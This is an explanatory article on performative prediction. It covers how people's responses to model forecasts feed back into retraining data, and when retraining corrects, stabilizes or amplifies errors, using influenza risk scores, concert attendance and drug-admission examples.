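# Correcting a predictive AI system by changing its data: feedback loops between human action and machine predictions

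## How predictions, human responses and training data form a loop

A predictive AI system uses patterns in past records to estimate something nobody knows yet, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will fall ill. Developers train the system by fitting a statistical model to those records. They usually have to retrain it, because circumstances change and old patterns stop holding. Retraining means fitting the model again on newly collected data and putting the new version into use. Between versions, people act on the predictions. A bank charges a risky applicant more interest, or a hospital writes to a patient at high risk. These actions change what happens, and the records of what happened become training data. This cycle, in which a model's predictions affect the data later used to train it or its successor, is a feedback loop. Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning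 theory that studies models whose use changes the data they predict.

Because of the loop, people who act on a prediction, or decide not to, also shape the next version of the system, usually without meaning to. This can remove an error in the machine, hide it or make it worse. The outcome depends a good deal on where in the loop the action falls.

### An influenza score, step by step

The loop has five steps: prediction, human response, outcome, record and retraining. An influenza risk score from Geisinger, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, illustrates them.

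Wolk, Lanyado and colleagues built the score from about nine years of primary-care records, covering 604,389 people in seasons when they had not had the influenza vaccine (*Prediction of Influenza Complications*, 2022). It estimates the chance that an unvaccinated person will catch influenza and then suffer a complication such as pneumonia, a hospital visit or death. Given one person who had complications and one who did not, the score ranks the first higher about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a simpler model based on the usual guideline risk factors. The developers counted the 10% of patients with the highest scores as high risk.

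That is the prediction. For the human response there is a randomized trial. Shermohammed, Goren and colleagues (2021), in *Informing patients that they are at high risk for serious complications*, divided 39,717 high-risk patients evenly into four groups. One group got only the usual vaccine promotion. The researchers told the other three that they were at high risk, with slightly different wording about where the judgment came from. Over the next 112 days the warned patients were 5.7% more likely to get vaccinated, and the wording made no significant difference. (The comparison group got no additional message of any kind, so part of the effect could come from one more reminder rather than from the news about risk.)

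The trial measured vaccination but not the last three steps, so the numbers here are invented. In this example, 1,000 flagged patients would all skip the vaccine without a warning, and 10% of them, or 100 people, would then have complications. A warning persuades 800 of them to get vaccinated, far more than the real messages did, and the vaccine halves each person's risk. Complications then occur in 20 of the 200 who ignored the warning and 40 of the 800 who heeded it, so the record contains 60 complications among 1,000 high-risk patients. If an analyst retrains the model on that record without a column for vaccination, it will give similar patients a risk score of about 6%, even though they are just as frail as before.

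Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, describe the same effect in warehouses. A forecast of a shortage leads a firm to restock early. The shortage never comes, and the sales history looks like that of a product with steady demand. Nobody can tell from the sales figures alone whether demand was steady or restocking masked changes in demand.

Geisinger's developers avoided the problem from the start by training only on unvaccinated people. A model they trained on everyone did worse, even when they tested it on a mixed population. In the invented example, excluding vaccinated patients would leave 200 patients with 20 complications, which is 10% again. This fully solves the problem only if the people who ignore a warning resemble those who heed it. There is reason to doubt that they do, because Wolk and colleagues could predict fairly well from the records who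 would get vaccinated, and they reweighted their data to check that differences between the two groups had not distorted their results.

### Three meanings of "correcting the machine"

People who say they have corrected a predictive system may mean that they overrode one of its outputs, changed the outcome it predicted, or changed what the next version will learn. A person can override an output without changing what the next version learns.

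Suppose a patient's influenza score is 3%, too low for a warning. Her doctor knows that she has been short of breath for months but never came in about it, so it isn't in her chart. The doctor treats her as high risk and vaccinates her. This is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation in a particular case. She stays well all winter.

The override corrected that one output. It may also have changed the outcome, though she might have stayed well regardless. But the override won't improve the next version of the score. If the developers train on everyone, she enters the data as a low-scoring patient who had no complications, which supports the score her doctor rejected. If they leave out vaccinated people, she won't be in the data. Either way, the next breathless patient with an empty chart will get the same low score. Noting the symptom in her chart might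 have done more good than the override, since the model works from the chart.

Leaving vaccinated people out of the training data changes what the next version of the system learns, but doesn't itself change any patient's score or health. Vaccinating a flagged patient can prevent her pneumonia without correcting any error, because the prediction may have been sound.

Xie and colleagues propose that organizations store each forecast with the rule for acting on it, the action taken, any human override and the outcome. That would at least keep the doctor's decision attached to the case. They concede that this record only shows the intervention, and that working out what would have happened without it takes further assumptions or experiments.

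### What counts as an error

In the invented example, the retrained score of 6% and the original score of 10% are both right. A manager deciding how many beds to set aside next winter should use 6% if the warnings will still be going out. Someone deciding who should get a warning needs the untreated risk of 10%, which is the chance of an outcome if nobody intervenes because of the prediction. A score can therefore be right about outcomes under current practice but wrong about untreated risk, so the claim that "the model was wrong" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies which of the two they mean.

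The original score of 10% was a prediction about unvaccinated people, so the fact that 60 complications occurred instead of the expected 100 doesn't show that the score was too high. One of the messages in the Geisinger trial made this condition explicit by telling patients that they were at high risk if not vaccinated. A conditional forecast stays true whether or not the patient acts on it. A single patient who is warned and then stays well all winter isn't evidence of a false alarm either, because on average nine in ten patients with an untreated risk of 10% would have stayed well anyway.

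People can confuse the two standards before anyone has used the model, and doing so can be dangerous. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes a model that estimated the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia. Its developers meant to use it to send low-risk patients home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because they had done well, but they had done well because hospitals often gave them intensive care. The estimate was accurate as long as that care continued. If doctors had relied on the model to send asthma patients home, those patients would probably have fared worse than predicted.

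### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The influenza warning made complications less likely, but other predictions make the predicted outcome more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), where he imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and within two days the rumor is true. He defines the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on its orbit. Merton worried most that people who believed the rumor could later cite the collapse as proof that they had been right from the start.

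His real example came from American labor unions. White members kept Black workers out, saying they were strikebreakers. Exclusion closed off so many other jobs that many of these workers did take strikebreaking work, which the members could then cite as evidence. To show that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers. Someone had to change the practice to settle the matter, because a closer look at the earlier facts would not have done so.

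Merton required the prophecy to start out false, but later writers mostly drop this condition. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, requires only that a public forecast change behavior in ways that raise the probability of the forecasted outcome. In this wider sense, a self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely because people respond to it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank that expects a default, charges a higher rate for the risk, and so helps cause the default. A self-defeating prediction instead makes the outcome less likely. The influenza warning is deliberately self-defeating. Merton mentions this type only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy".

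The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions to a published forecast would always make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts from the same year, replied that a correct public forecast exists as long as outcomes respond to forecasts continuously, that is, without jumps.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) restates the argument as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome it leads to, both from 0 to 100%. On the diagonal, forecast and outcome are equal. Outcomes cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the curve of outcomes starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after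 publication.

The influenza numbers show it at work. Suppose the hospital publishes a single forecast for the 1,000 patients, and each percentage point in it persuades another 8% of them to get vaccinated. A forecast of *f* percent then leads to complications in 10 − 0.4*f* percent:

| Published forecast | Patients vaccinated | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 6% |
| 6% | 48% | 7.6% |
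| 7.1% | 57% | 7.1% |

The forecast of 7.1% comes true. Such a forecast may not exist if the response to forecasts is not continuous. Suppose the hospital instead sends warnings only when the forecast is 8% or higher, and a warning always persuades 800 people. Then every forecast of 8% or higher leads to an outcome of 6%, and every lower forecast leads to 10%, so no published forecast can be right.

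Even when a correct forecast exists, it may lead to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. With the correct forecast of 7.1% on the notice, about 71 patients have complications, compared with 60 under the incorrect forecast of 10%, because the lower figure alarms fewer patients. There may also be several correct forecasts. In Merton's parable, a confident public belief that the bank would survive would have come true just as surely as the rumor did, and the 1954 argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

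The argument also doesn't help anyone find the correct forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know people's entire response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, and might never learn this. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed, for a general model of an economy with uncertainty, that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

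The economists considered one forecast for everybody, whereas a risk score is a separate prediction for each person. The counterpart of their correct forecast is a stable point, a model that fits the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) summarizes and extends results showing that retraining reaches a stable point if the model's influence on the data is small enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the resulting data give no reason to doubt the model, although a better one may exist.

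### What a loop can change

The terms "self-fulfilling" and "self-defeating" describe the direction in which a prediction pushes the outcome. Loops also differ in which part of the data they alter. Fybish and Susnjak, following an earlier taxonomy by Pagan and colleagues, distinguish the kinds below. The influenza examples are hypothetical.

| What changes | How | Influenza example |
|---|---|---|
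| The person | A decision alters someone's actual characteristics | A warned patient gives up smoking |
| The recorded features | A decision alters a value that the model uses as input | A warned patient sees the doctor more often, who enters a lung disease that nobody had noticed |
| The outcome | A decision makes the predicted event more or less likely | The vaccine prevents a case of pneumonia |
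| The sample | Decisions shift the share of each group in the data | Patients who heed warnings drop out of a training set that covers only the unvaccinated |
| The model | Earlier predictions determine which cases supply training or test data | Doctors test only flagged patients for influenza, so every confirmed case comes from that group |

Fybish and Susnjak add a sixth kind, the adversarial loop, in which people who know about the system change their own data to get the result they want. The kinds can occur together, and a single warning could easily trigger the first four. Only some of them involve a change in what happens to people. In the testing example, nobody's health changes, but the next version of the score will still underestimate how often unflagged patients catch influenza.

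## When retraining corrects an initial error and when it amplifies it

Suppose the hospital in the influenza example publishes a forecast each autumn and retrains its model each spring on the winter's record. It first forecasts that 10% of high-risk patients will have complications, and 6% do. The next forecast is therefore 6%. This alarms fewer people, and 7.6% have complications. The following forecasts are 7.6%, 7.0% and 7.2%, approaching 7.1%, the only forecast that comes true. The economists' forecaster had to know in advance how people would respond in order to find this forecast, but the hospital can reach it by repeatedly retraining on the outcomes.

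In other loops, retraining can swing forever between two wrong forecasts or move further from the stable point each time. In the simplest case, which of these happens depends only on how people respond to the forecast, not on the size of the first error.

### The simplest case

Hardt considers a case in which the average outcome equals *s* plus *b* times the deployed prediction. The term *s* doesn't depend on the model. The feedback coefficient, *b*, is the amount by which the average outcome changes when the prediction rises by one unit. It is positive for self-fulfilling predictions and negative for self-defeating ones. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. There *s* might represent the quality of the video, and *b* the extra watching due to the display. In the influenza example, *s* is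 10 and *b* is −0.4.

For an example with rounder numbers, suppose a town forecasts attendance, in hundreds of people, at its free annual concert. Without a forecast, 2,000 people would come, so *s* = 20. If *b* is 0.5, each extra hundred people in the forecast brings another 50 to the concert, perhaps because they expect a big crowd to mean a good evening. If *b* is −0.5, each extra hundred keeps 50 people at home because they hate queues. Assume for now that attendance doesn't vary randomly around its average.

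The town retrains by picking the forecast that would have had the smallest squared error at the latest concert. That is simply the attendance, so each new forecast equals the crowd that the old one produced:

*f*(*t* + 1) = *s* + *b* × *f*(*t*)

A stable point is a forecast that reproduces itself, so that *f* = *s* + *b* × *f*. Solving for *f* gives *s*/(1 − *b*). Subtracting this value from both sides of the first equation shows how the distance from the stable point develops:

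*f*(*t* + 1) − *s*/(1 − *b*) = *b* × [*f*(*t*) − *s*/(1 − *b*)]

Every retraining multiplies the distance by *b*. With a first forecast of 15, the town gets these sequences:

| *b* | Forecasts, in hundreds | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15, 27.5, 33.75, 36.9, 38.4 | Towards 40 |
| −0.5 | 15, 12.5, 13.75, 13.1, 13.4 | Towards 13.3 |
| −1 | 15, 5, 15, 5, 15 | Back and forth around 10 |
| 1.2 | 15, 38, 65.6, 98.7, 138.5 | Ever higher |

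In the last row the formula puts the stable point at −100, a crowd of minus 10,000 people, and the forecasts run away from it. If *b* is exactly 1, there is no stable point, and the forecast grows by 2,000 people a year. If *b* is below −1, the swings get wider. (Clinical risk scores can also swing back and forth if doctors treat whoever the latest version flags.)

The town's statisticians do the same thing in all four rows. The value of *b* depends on how the townspeople react to the forecast, which the town can influence a little, for instance by printing the number on the poster or leaving it off.

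### What retraining forgets

If *b* is 0.5 and the town starts from an absurd forecast of 100, the next forecasts are 70, 55 and 47.5, and they too approach 40. Retraining corrects the initial error in the sense that its effect on later forecasts shrinks toward zero.

But 40 is twice the crowd that would have come without a forecast. The first forecast of 15 was only 5 below *s*, and the forecasts end up 20 above it. The gap between the forecast and the actual crowd halves every year, from 12.5 to 6.25 to 3.1, so an official who compares the two will see steady improvement while the forecast moves away from *s*. The forecast is still fine for ordering buses, since 4,000 people will come, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of how much the town likes the concert. At *b* = 0.9, the stable point is 200, ten times *s*.

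Under retraining, the effect of a single intervention fades at the same rate as that of a single error. If a council member who knows the town well overrides the forecast one year and publishes 20, the true value of *s*, the next forecasts are 30, 35 and 37.5. If everybody instead ignores the forecast for one year, 2,000 people come, the next forecast is 20, and the forecasts climb towards 40 again. The value they settle at changes only if people permanently change their response or the developers change how they train the model. If everybody ignored the forecast every year, *b* would be zero, and one retraining would take the forecast to 20 and keep it there.

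How quickly this happens also depends on *b*. From a first forecast of 15, the town gets within 100 people of the stable point in five retrainings if *b* is 0.5. If *b* is 0.9, it needs 50 retrainings, which take 50 years at one concert a year. Retraining can therefore converge in theory but too slowly to be useful.

When a model makes predictions for many kinds of cases, Hardt shows that the same equation holds for each kind, provided the model is flexible enough to fit each one. This remains true if the model changes how often each kind appears in the data, as long as none disappears. Police patrols can break this condition, because places without patrols may drop out of the crime records, and the allocation of patrols can then become more and more lopsided. If *b* is the same for every kind of case, retraining multiplies every *s* by the same factor, so the predicted levels are wrong but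 the ranking is right. If *b* varies, the ranking can also be wrong. For example, a concert with *s* = 20 and *b* = 0.5 settles at 40, while a football match with *s* = 30 and no feedback stays at 30. The model then ranks the concert above the match, although more people would have come to the match if nobody had published a prediction.

### The general condition

Most models have many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and people may respond to them in more complicated ways. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) found a condition that covers such models in the paper that founded the field, which is also called *Performative Prediction*. It involves three quantities:

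- The sensitivity of the data, ε. If the parameters of two models differ by one unit, the data that result from using them differ by at most ε. The measure of difference is the average distance by which someone would have to move the data points of one set to turn it into the other.
- The strong convexity of the loss, γ. The loss is the measure of error that training minimizes, and γ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point.
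- The smoothness of the loss, *L*. This is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

Retraining always converges to a single stable point if ε is smaller than γ/*L*. Each round then multiplies the distance from that point by at most ε*L*/γ.

Training stops at the parameters where the slope of the average loss is zero. If the developers deploy a model that lies a distance *d* from the previous one, the data shift by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope at the old optimum by at most *L*ε*d*. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the parameters have to move by at most *L*ε*d*/γ to reach a slope of zero again. If that is less than *d*, the steps shrink towards zero with each retraining. For the concert, γ and *L* are both 2, because the loss is the squared error, and ε is the size of *b*, so the condition holds when *b* is between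 −1 and 1, as before.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of its assumptions fails. In their most surprising counterexample, the loss is a straight line, with no curvature. A straight line is lowest at one end of the permitted range, so training always picks an extreme. Even the slightest response in the data can then reverse the slope, and the model jumps between the two extremes forever. Convergence therefore depends on the choice of loss as well as on how people respond to the model.

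The condition protects against the worst case, and some loops that violate it still settle. Developers rarely know ε, which is the harder problem in practice. Hardt argues that the influence of real models is often too strong for a theory that treats it as a small disturbance.

### Stable and optimal models

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if no other would have a lower error when each is judged on the data its own use produces. They illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to two equally large groups of students.

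Without predictions, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would pass a course. The college publishes a predicted pass rate for each group, with A's above 50% and B's below it by the same amount. For each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the group's actual pass rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction. Retraining settles on 63.3% for A and 36.7% for B, and both predictions come true. If the college instead publishes 70% and 30%, the pass rates become 65% and 35%, so both predictions are off by five points. Yet the average squared error for a student falls slightly, from 0.2322 to 0.2300. The more extreme predictions push the two groups' pass rates further apart, which makes individual results easier to predict, and this lowers the error by more than the five-point misses raise it. No other pair of predictions gives a lower error, so this is the optimal model.

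Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the error learning, which fits the model to the current data, and steering, which pushes people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Retraining uses only learning, though its predictions may steer people by accident. "Optimal" refers only to the forecaster's error. Under the optimal model, 35% of group B pass, compared with 36.7% under the stable model and 40% if the college had said nothing.

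Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that to check stability, it is enough to train a new model on the current data and see whether it comes out the same. To check that a model is optimal, one would have to know what would have happened under every other model. For a strongly convex loss whose value doesn't change too abruptly with the data, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most proportional to ε/γ. It therefore hardly matters which of the two the developers end up with if people barely respond to the predictions, though the two may be far apart if the response is strong.

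### Restraining a strong response

Developers often add a penalty for large predictions to the loss. This is called regularization, and its usual purpose is to keep a model from fitting accidents in its data. Hardt shows that it can also weaken a feedback loop. If the penalty is *w* times the squared prediction, each retraining gives

*f*(*t* + 1) = [*s* + *b* × *f*(*t*)] / (1 + *w*)

and the forecasts converge whenever the size of *b* is below 1 + *w*. Since the developers choose *w*, they can make it as large as they need.

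With a penalty of *w* = 1, the runaway concert forecast (*b* = 1.2) rises from 15 to 19, 21.4 and 22.8 and eventually settles at 25. However, a forecast of 25 brings a crowd of 20 + 1.2 × 25 = 50. The penalty stops the runaway but leaves the town expecting 2,500 people every year when 5,000 come.

Hardt accepts this because he cares about the ranking, which doesn't change if *b* is the same for every case. The penalized forecast settles at *s*/(1 + *w* − *b*), which equals *s* if *w* equals *b*. If the feedback is positive and the town knows its strength, it can also use the penalty to make its forecast settle at 20, the crowd that would come without a forecast. In medicine, the corresponding number would be the untreated risk, but Hardt's penalty can't be set to recover it because a useful warning makes *b* negative and *w* can't be negative.

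A platform that only needs to put items in order can also rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the order then converges to that of the model-independent part, however strong the positive feedback. For example, he argues that if clicks depend 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, the ranking will still reflect quality in the long run. His formula implies that the deviation shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so reducing it to a tenth of its original size may take up to 22 rounds. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a prominent position helps every item equally, which Hardt relaxes only for feedback that leaves the quality ranking undistorted. If cheerful videos gain more from the top spot than sad ones, the final ranking will depend on cheerfulness as well as quality, just as the concert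 overtook the match.

### Recovering the response from past forecasts

To choose the right penalty, or to work out *s*, the town has to know *b*. Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to find it. Since each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by *b*, it also multiplies the change from one forecast to the next by *b*. Dividing one change by the previous one therefore gives *b*:

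- The forecasts 15, 27.5 and 33.75 differ by 12.5 and 6.25, so *b* = 6.25/12.5 = 0.5.
- The second forecast was *s* + 0.5 × 15 = 27.5, so *s* = 20.

The town has now learned how many people would come without a forecast, and it never had to stop publishing one. The method even works on a runaway loop: the forecasts 15, 38 and 65.6 give *b* = 27.6/23 = 1.2 and again *s* = 20. If this were reliable in practice, anyone could recover an untreated risk from old versions of a model. (With a penalty in place, the ratio has to be multiplied by 1 + *w*.)

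The calculation relies on attendance never differing from its average. Suppose 300 people more than average come to the first concert and 300 fewer to the second. The forecasts are then 15, 30.5 and 32.25, from which the town would calculate *b* = 0.11 and *s* = 28.8. It would conclude that almost nobody pays attention to the forecast and that 2,880 people would come anyway. A town with one concert a year has too little data to average out such variation, as a platform with millions of visitors can.

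Limited data also disturb the loop itself. If attendance typically varies by 300 people around its average, the forecast keeps wandering around the stable point, typically by about 350 people if *b* is 0.5 and by about 690 if *b* is 0.9, because chance variation in one crowd affects the next. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on samples still ends up close to the stable point, but their proof requires ε to be below half of γ/*L* and an enormous amount of data. For records with ten values each, getting twice as close takes about a thousand times as many records. Hardt needs only one record per deployed version if the developers adjust the model by small steps that shrink over time, though his proof covers only squared error and a straight-line response.

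Outside drift can also distort the estimates of *b* and *s*. Say the town grows, and *s* rises from 20 to 24 between the first concert and the second. The forecasts are 15, 27.5 and 37.75, and the calculation gives *b* = 0.82 and *s* = 15.2. Anyone relying on these estimates would mistake the town's growth for the influence of the forecast. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates *b* if *s* or *b* changes over time, unless we know more about how they change.

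Even with drift, the effect of the starting point fades with retraining, as long as the size of *b* stays below some limit smaller than 1. But the forecasts lag behind the changing crowd, and feedback makes them lag further. If *s* rises by 100 people every year and nobody responds to the forecast, the forecast is always 100 people too low, because it repeats last year's crowd. With *b* = 0.5 the shortfall settles at 200 people, and with *b* = 0.9 at 1,000. Frequent retraining helps more in such a town than calculations with a fixed *s* would suggest.

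### Responses that don't follow a straight line

A stable loop may be a runaway that has reached a limit, since no response stays linear forever. If the concert ground holds 10,000 people, the runaway forecast, in hundreds of people, goes 15, 38, 65.6, 98.7, 100 and then stays at 100. The town predicts a full ground and gets one every year. This fully meets the definition of a stable point, yet nothing in the data shows that only 2,000 people would have come without the forecast.

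A curved response can also produce several stable points, and then retraining doesn't undo the effect of the initial error. Suppose only 1,000 people come if the forecast is below 2,500, because the concert looks like a flop, and 4,000 come otherwise. If the first forecast is 1,500, attendance is 1,000 and stays there after retraining. If the first forecast is 3,000, attendance is 4,000 and stays there. The initial error permanently affects attendance, even though the retrained forecasts are exactly right from the second concert on.

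A probability can't rise above 100%, so the response of a yes-or-no outcome has to flatten out somewhere. Hardt shows that his equation holds exactly despite this curve if the response is a straight line on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and the developers use the standard loss for that scale.

Cutoffs are harder to handle, and they are common because people like to act once a score passes some threshold. In the earlier example, the hospital sends warnings only when the forecast is 8% or higher, and the warnings cut complications from 10% to 6%. Retraining on the latest winter then produces forecasts that alternate between 10% and 6% indefinitely. Such cases don't meet the condition on ε, because a tiny change in the forecast near the cutoff causes a large change in the data.

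The hospital could instead retrain on all past winters. The forecast is then the average of all the outcomes so far, and it runs 10, 6, 8, 7.3, 8, 7.6, 8, approaching 8. Complications still alternate between 6% and 10%. Once the forecast is near 8, it misses by about two points each winter, alternately too high and too low, so the errors roughly cancel out over time.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a stability guarantee for learning methods with "no regret". Over many rounds, the average loss of such a method is hardly higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, as the squared error of a single forecast is. If the developers pick at random among all the versions the method has produced, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model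 would do noticeably better on the data the mixture generates. The proof requires a bounded loss but no assumption about how people respond. The random choice is essential because a single stable model may not exist. Even when one exists, finding it can be computationally intractable if people respond strongly to the predictions, according to a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that Farina and Perdomo cite.

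In the hospital example, this guarantee may do little for the patients. The forecasts are stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense, yet patients get a warning every second winter for no medical reason. Among the 1,000 high-risk patients, 60 have complications in one winter and 100 in the next. If the hospital published a forecast of 10% every year, it would be wrong by four percentage points each time, but 60 patients would have complications every winter.

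Training on the whole history dampens the swings in self-defeating forecasts, but it also makes self-fulfilling forecasts converge more slowly. At *b* = −1, the concert forecasts go 15, 5, 10 and stay at 10 instead of swinging forever. At *b* = 0.5, the town needs about 200 concerts to get within 100 people of the stable point, compared with five if it uses only the latest concert.

An earlier result, from Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), supports the same doubt about stability. Perdomo revisited Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts must fail, and proved that a forecaster who may randomize can always find calibrated predictions efficiently if the predictions affect only the outcomes and not the features of the cases. Predictions are calibrated when, for example, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Unlike the 1954 argument,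 his proof doesn't assume that outcomes respond continuously to predictions.

Perdomo then shows how bad a calibrated forecast can be. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point lower otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% will be right on average, since the event happens half the time. This calibrated forecast passes every check on its own data but gives people no information. Its squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast can have. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an error of 0.01, because the event would then almost never or almost always happen.

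Most of this theory assumes that people have no memory. Under this assumption, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Patients who remember last year's false alarm don't behave that way. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the entire history of models, but their guarantee compares the forecasts with a fixed model only on the data that actually arose. It doesn't cover how people would have behaved if they had seen that fixed model from the beginning.

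Time may be the tightest limit. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture of models with far fewer releases, roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. If the response is weak enough, averaging the parameters of the models in that mixture gives a single stable model. They also prove that, at high precision, no method can do much better in the worst case. A hospital that revises its influenza score once a winter could need decades to stabilize a model with 20 parameters.

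## Acting on a warning: prevented outcomes that make the danger look small

The hospital's influenza forecast fell from 10% to 6% because the warnings worked. If every patient had heeded them and the vaccine had been perfect, the next forecast would have been 0%, and the record would have looked the same as if every warning had been a false alarm.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a medical model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model appears to get worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. Each infection the drugs prevent makes the model look wrong when someone later checks its predictions.

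The same thing can happen within hours. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall. Anyone who compares the predictions with the outcomes without accounting for the treatment will conclude that the model overestimates the risk. This apparent error becomes a real one if the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes and then uses the lower scores to decide who needs treatment.

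### What the replacement score estimates

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyzed this kind of retraining with a causal model. They distinguish three types of patient characteristics:

- fixed ones, such as age;
- ones that the model uses and doctors can change, such as current medication;
- ones that affect the outcome but are invisible to the model, such as blood pressure in their example.

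The model computes its score before the doctors intervene, and the outcome comes afterwards. The developers retrain the model on characteristics from before the intervention and the outcome from after it, so the data omit whatever the doctors did in between.

The original score comes from a time when doctors had no score to act on. It estimates P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of the outcome *Y* for someone with the characteristics *X*. The replacement comes from a time when doctors were acting on the original score, ρ₀. It estimates

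P(*Y* | *X*, do[ρ₀(*X*)])

where "do" stands for the act of computing the original score and giving it to the doctors. This would cause no trouble if the hospital went on using the original score as well. But a replacement takes the original score away, along with the treatment decisions that made the replacement accurate. Liley and colleagues call this practice naive updating.

### A drug that stops looking dangerous

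One of their examples is a drug that makes emergency admissions more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients who take the drug have a 50% chance of an emergency admission during the year, and that stopping it in January cuts this to 10%. A new group of patients on the drug arrives every January. Doctors use the model's score to decide whom to take off the drug, and the developers retrain the model in December. The training data list who was on the drug when the model computed the score, but not who stopped. If the doctors take everybody off it, the data will contain a large group of "patients on the drug" with few admissions.

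Suppose first that the intensity of treatment equals the score, so that doctors who see a score of 50% stop the drug for half of the patients:

| Score in January | Patients who stop the drug | Admissions, and next year's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 38% |
| 38% | 38% | 34.8% |
| 34.8% | 34.8% | 36.1% |

The scores approach 35.7%. This is the earlier recursion with *s* = 50 and a feedback coefficient of −0.4.

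At the stable point, 357 of every 1,000 patients have an emergency admission. If the hospital had never retrained, the number would have been 300, even though the original score would have looked 20 points too high every year. If doctors had stopped the drug for everyone, it would have been 100.

Now suppose the doctors take everyone with a score above 30% off the drug. The retrained scores then alternate, as they did with the cutoff for influenza warnings. Here they switch between 50% and 10%, and each version perfectly describes the year before it.

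Liley and colleagues prove a theorem about such sequences, assuming that a higher score always leads to more intervention and that more intervention always lowers the risk. A higher current score then produces a lower next score, so there is exactly one stable point. If the next score falls by one point or more for each extra point in the current score near that stable point, the scores never settle unless they start exactly there, and they end up alternating between two values. The scores converge if the next score responds gently enough to the current one across the whole range.

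The steepness is how strongly treatment responds to the score multiplied by how strongly the risk responds to treatment. In the table, one more point in the score takes another 1% of patients off the drug, which lowers admissions by 0.4 points. Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which the scores never settle even though doctors change very little about the patient, because the risk is extremely sensitive to that small change.

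The theorem assumes smooth responses, so it doesn't cover the 30% cutoff, but a more gradual rule gives much the same result. Suppose doctors take nobody off the drug at a score of 25%, everybody at 35%, and a steadily rising share in between. The stable point is 30%, but each extra point in the score there lowers admissions by four points, and scores that start at 50% still alternate between 50% and 10%. With a steady rise like this one, the doctors would have to spread the change over more than 40 points of the score to be sure that the scores settle.

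Even after a score stabilizes, using it to guide treatment may allocate care poorly. In another example from Liley and colleagues, half of the patients have an untreated risk of 27% and the other half 73%. The stable scores are 23% and 63%, and treating patients according to them leaves an average risk of 42.8%. Giving the same total amount of treatment only to the high-risk half would lower the average to 42.3%. Scores of 0% and 100% would produce this better allocation, although both are wrong as predictions. The difference is small, but it shows that a model can accurately predict risk after accounting for its own effect and still not lead to the best use of limited care.

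In a part of the preprint that was not peer reviewed, Liley and colleagues consider keeping every old score in use and acting on the new one afterwards. Each score then describes the situation in which doctors use it. However, the interventions pile up, possibly at unlimited cost, and the scores can become chaotic under some conditions.

### Why a better method can look worse

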